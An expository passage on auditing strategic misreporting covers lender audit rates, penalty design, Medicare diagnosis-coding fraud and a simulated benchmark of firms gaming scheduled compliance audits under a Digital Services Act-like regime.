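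A lender may also have to learn which gains to remove. Audits give limited evidence of this, because a person who decides not to lie leaves no record of the lie they considered. Over T rounds of learning, the smallest achievable extra loss compared with the ideal audit rate grows roughly as √T when applicants' gains vary smoothly and each can fake only one feature. It can grow as T^(2/3) when many applicants share the same gain. After a million rounds, these losses would be 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, ignoring constants.

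### When more auditing does harm

Audits sometimes accuse honest people. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are qualified, faking costs 0.4, and the loss from being caught, Δ, is 6. Suppose also that an audit that detects a false report with probability p wrongly flags an honest applicant with probability 0.2p. Unqualified applicants stop faking when p reaches 10 percent, because their expected loss then equals the 0.6 they gain by faking.

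| Detection probability | False reports approved | Qualified applicants the audit wrongly flags | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | 475 | 5 | 52% |
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 99% |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 95% |
| 80% | 0 | 80 | 92% |
| 90% | 0 | 0 (none apply) | 50% |

Raising the audit rate above 10 percent can only hurt honest applicants, because no false reports are left to deter. At 90 percent, the risk of a false accusation outweighs the value of the loan, and qualified applicants stop applying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that, in this simple model, accuracy peaks at exactly the audit rate where gaming stops, provided that deterrence improves accuracy enough to justify auditing at all.

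The peak is less sharp when applicants differ. In a simulation of 12,000 people, the lender did best at about 80 percent detection, while social welfare was highest at about 75 percent. The lender audited more than was best for society because it did not bear the harm to people it wrongly accused. These percentages depend on invented costs and error rates, so they are not a guide for real lenders.

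### Severe penalties or frequent checks

A 10 percent chance of losing 6 deters an applicant as much as a 15 percent chance of losing 4. In the example above, the first policy wrongly flags 10 honest people per 1,000, while the second wrongly flags 15 but penalizes each of them less.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that a lender that ignores the harm of false accusations will choose the highest permitted penalty and the least detection. This saves on checks and wrongly rejects fewer good customers. If the harm to an accused person grows faster than the penalty, society may prefer a lower one. When that harm is proportional to Δ²/2, the best value is

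Δ = √[2(qα + a) / (κqα)]

Here q is the qualified share of applicants, α is the rate of false accusations relative to detection, a is the cost of detection, and κ is the weight on the harm. With q = 0.5, α = 0.2, a = 0.1 and κ = 0.25, the best Δ is 4, but a lender with a legal limit of 6 would choose 6. Before applying κ, the total harm to accused people per 1,000 applicants would be 180 (10 × 18) at Δ = 6 and 120 (15 × 8) at Δ = 4.

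The formula for the penalty doesn't include the gain from faking, so if faking became more profitable, society would want more checks but the same penalty. That conclusion depends on the assumed form of the harm, and the model leaves out appeals, which could reduce that harm.

Another assumption is that the chance of detection doesn't depend on the size of the lie. If large lies are much easier to detect, agents can gain by spreading a lie over several features. Suppose faking 1 unit of a single feature carries a 40 percent chance of detection, and the chance is proportional to the square of the amount. Faking half a unit of each of two features then carries a 10 percent chance of detection on each, or a 19 percent chance of being caught at least once. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simulations, agents did spread their lies this way. Auditing remained worthwhile until even large lies usually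 escaped detection.

### What the model implies for Medicare

An insurer that adds a false code for vascular disease receives $3,620. If Medicare's only response is to take the money back, the insurer comes out ahead on average unless detection is certain, ignoring the staff time needed to add the code. With a 5 percent chance of detection, an insurer that is caught would have to lose $72,400, or 20 times the payment, including the repayment itself, to remove the incentive.

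Medicare's enforcement appears much weaker than that. Penalties are rare, and the $100.7 million spent on audits in 2023 was about a quarter of 1 percent of the $38 billion that heavier coding cost that year. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the incentives, because some of that $38 billion paid for true diagnoses and insurers may also fear lawsuits or bad publicity.

Medicare could increase an insurer's expected loss from false reports without fines by applying the error rate in a random sample to all of the insurer's reports. Suppose an insurer reports diabetes for 1,000 people at $1,284 each, and 200 of the reports are false. An audit of 100 reports would find about 20 false ones. Taking back only those payments would cost the insurer $25,680, but applying the 20 percent rate to all 1,000 reports would cost it $256,800, its entire gain from the false reports. Chance would typically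 move the estimated rate by about 4 percentage points, which would change the repayment by roughly $51,000. An auditor might also reject a true diagnosis because a doctor's notes were incomplete, and this method would multiply that mistake too.

The review of stroke codes shows that auditors can establish which codes are wrong, but it doesn't measure how many false codes insurers chose not to submit because they expected an audit. To measure that, an investigator could compare how insurers' reporting of a diagnosis changed after they learned that auditors would check it with how their reporting of similar diagnoses without new audits changed.

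### Firms that know the audit dates

The audit models above assume that agents know the chance of an audit but not exactly when or where it will happen. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests what can go wrong when a firm knows the dates. It uses simulated firms and data in a setting that resembles that of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to report on content moderation every six months.

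A firm reports a percentage in each of 12 rounds, based on a sample of up to 1,000 cases. In an audited round, the auditor sees the true percentage and flags the report if the difference exceeds

1.96 × √[m(1 − m)/n]

where m is the reported share and n is the sample size. This allows for chance variation. Around a share of 50 percent, the permitted difference is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for 100.

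The table shows the round in which the auditor first flagged a report, averaged over 30 simulations. Rounds are numbered from 0. A firm that exaggerates in a given round always exaggerates by 5 points, and the firm in the third column knows the planned audit dates.

| Audit policy | Firm always exaggerates | Firm exaggerates only when it expects no audit | Firm exaggerates and cuts its sample to 100 |
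|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | Never | 2.0 |
| Two planned audits, with more after a large difference | 4.0 | Never | Never |

Choosing the audit dates at random did not help when the auditor announced them. When Burnat and Davidson kept the four random dates secret, the auditor caught the misreporting firm in every simulation. Detection came at round 1.3 on average for a firm that always exaggerated, and at round 2.1 for one that guessed the dates and reported honestly in the rounds it guessed. A regulator can therefore deter misreporting by announcing how often it will audit, while keeping the dates secret.

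Secret dates don't solve the problem of small samples. The policy that added audits after a large difference led to more audits of the firm that cut its sample, but the firm's 5-point exaggeration stayed within the wider difference permitted for small samples. A minimum sample size catches this tactic, although it would also flag honest firms that have few cases to report.

Burnat and Davidson also tested a firm that calculated its percentage in five defensible ways and reported the highest. The firm exaggerated by 4.5 points on average, and an auditor checking every third round first flagged it in round 2.7 on average. A stricter standard of evidence, meant to limit false alarms across all four audits, delayed the first flag to round 4.2 on average. With the ordinary standard, the auditor flagged about 5 percent of the audited reports from honest firms whose figures varied by chance.

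The benchmark gives firms no profits or penalties, so it can't show which tactic a real firm would choose. A firm that didn't know the audit dates could still exaggerate by 3 points in every round and pass every audit, if its reported share were 50 percent and the sample were a full 1,000.
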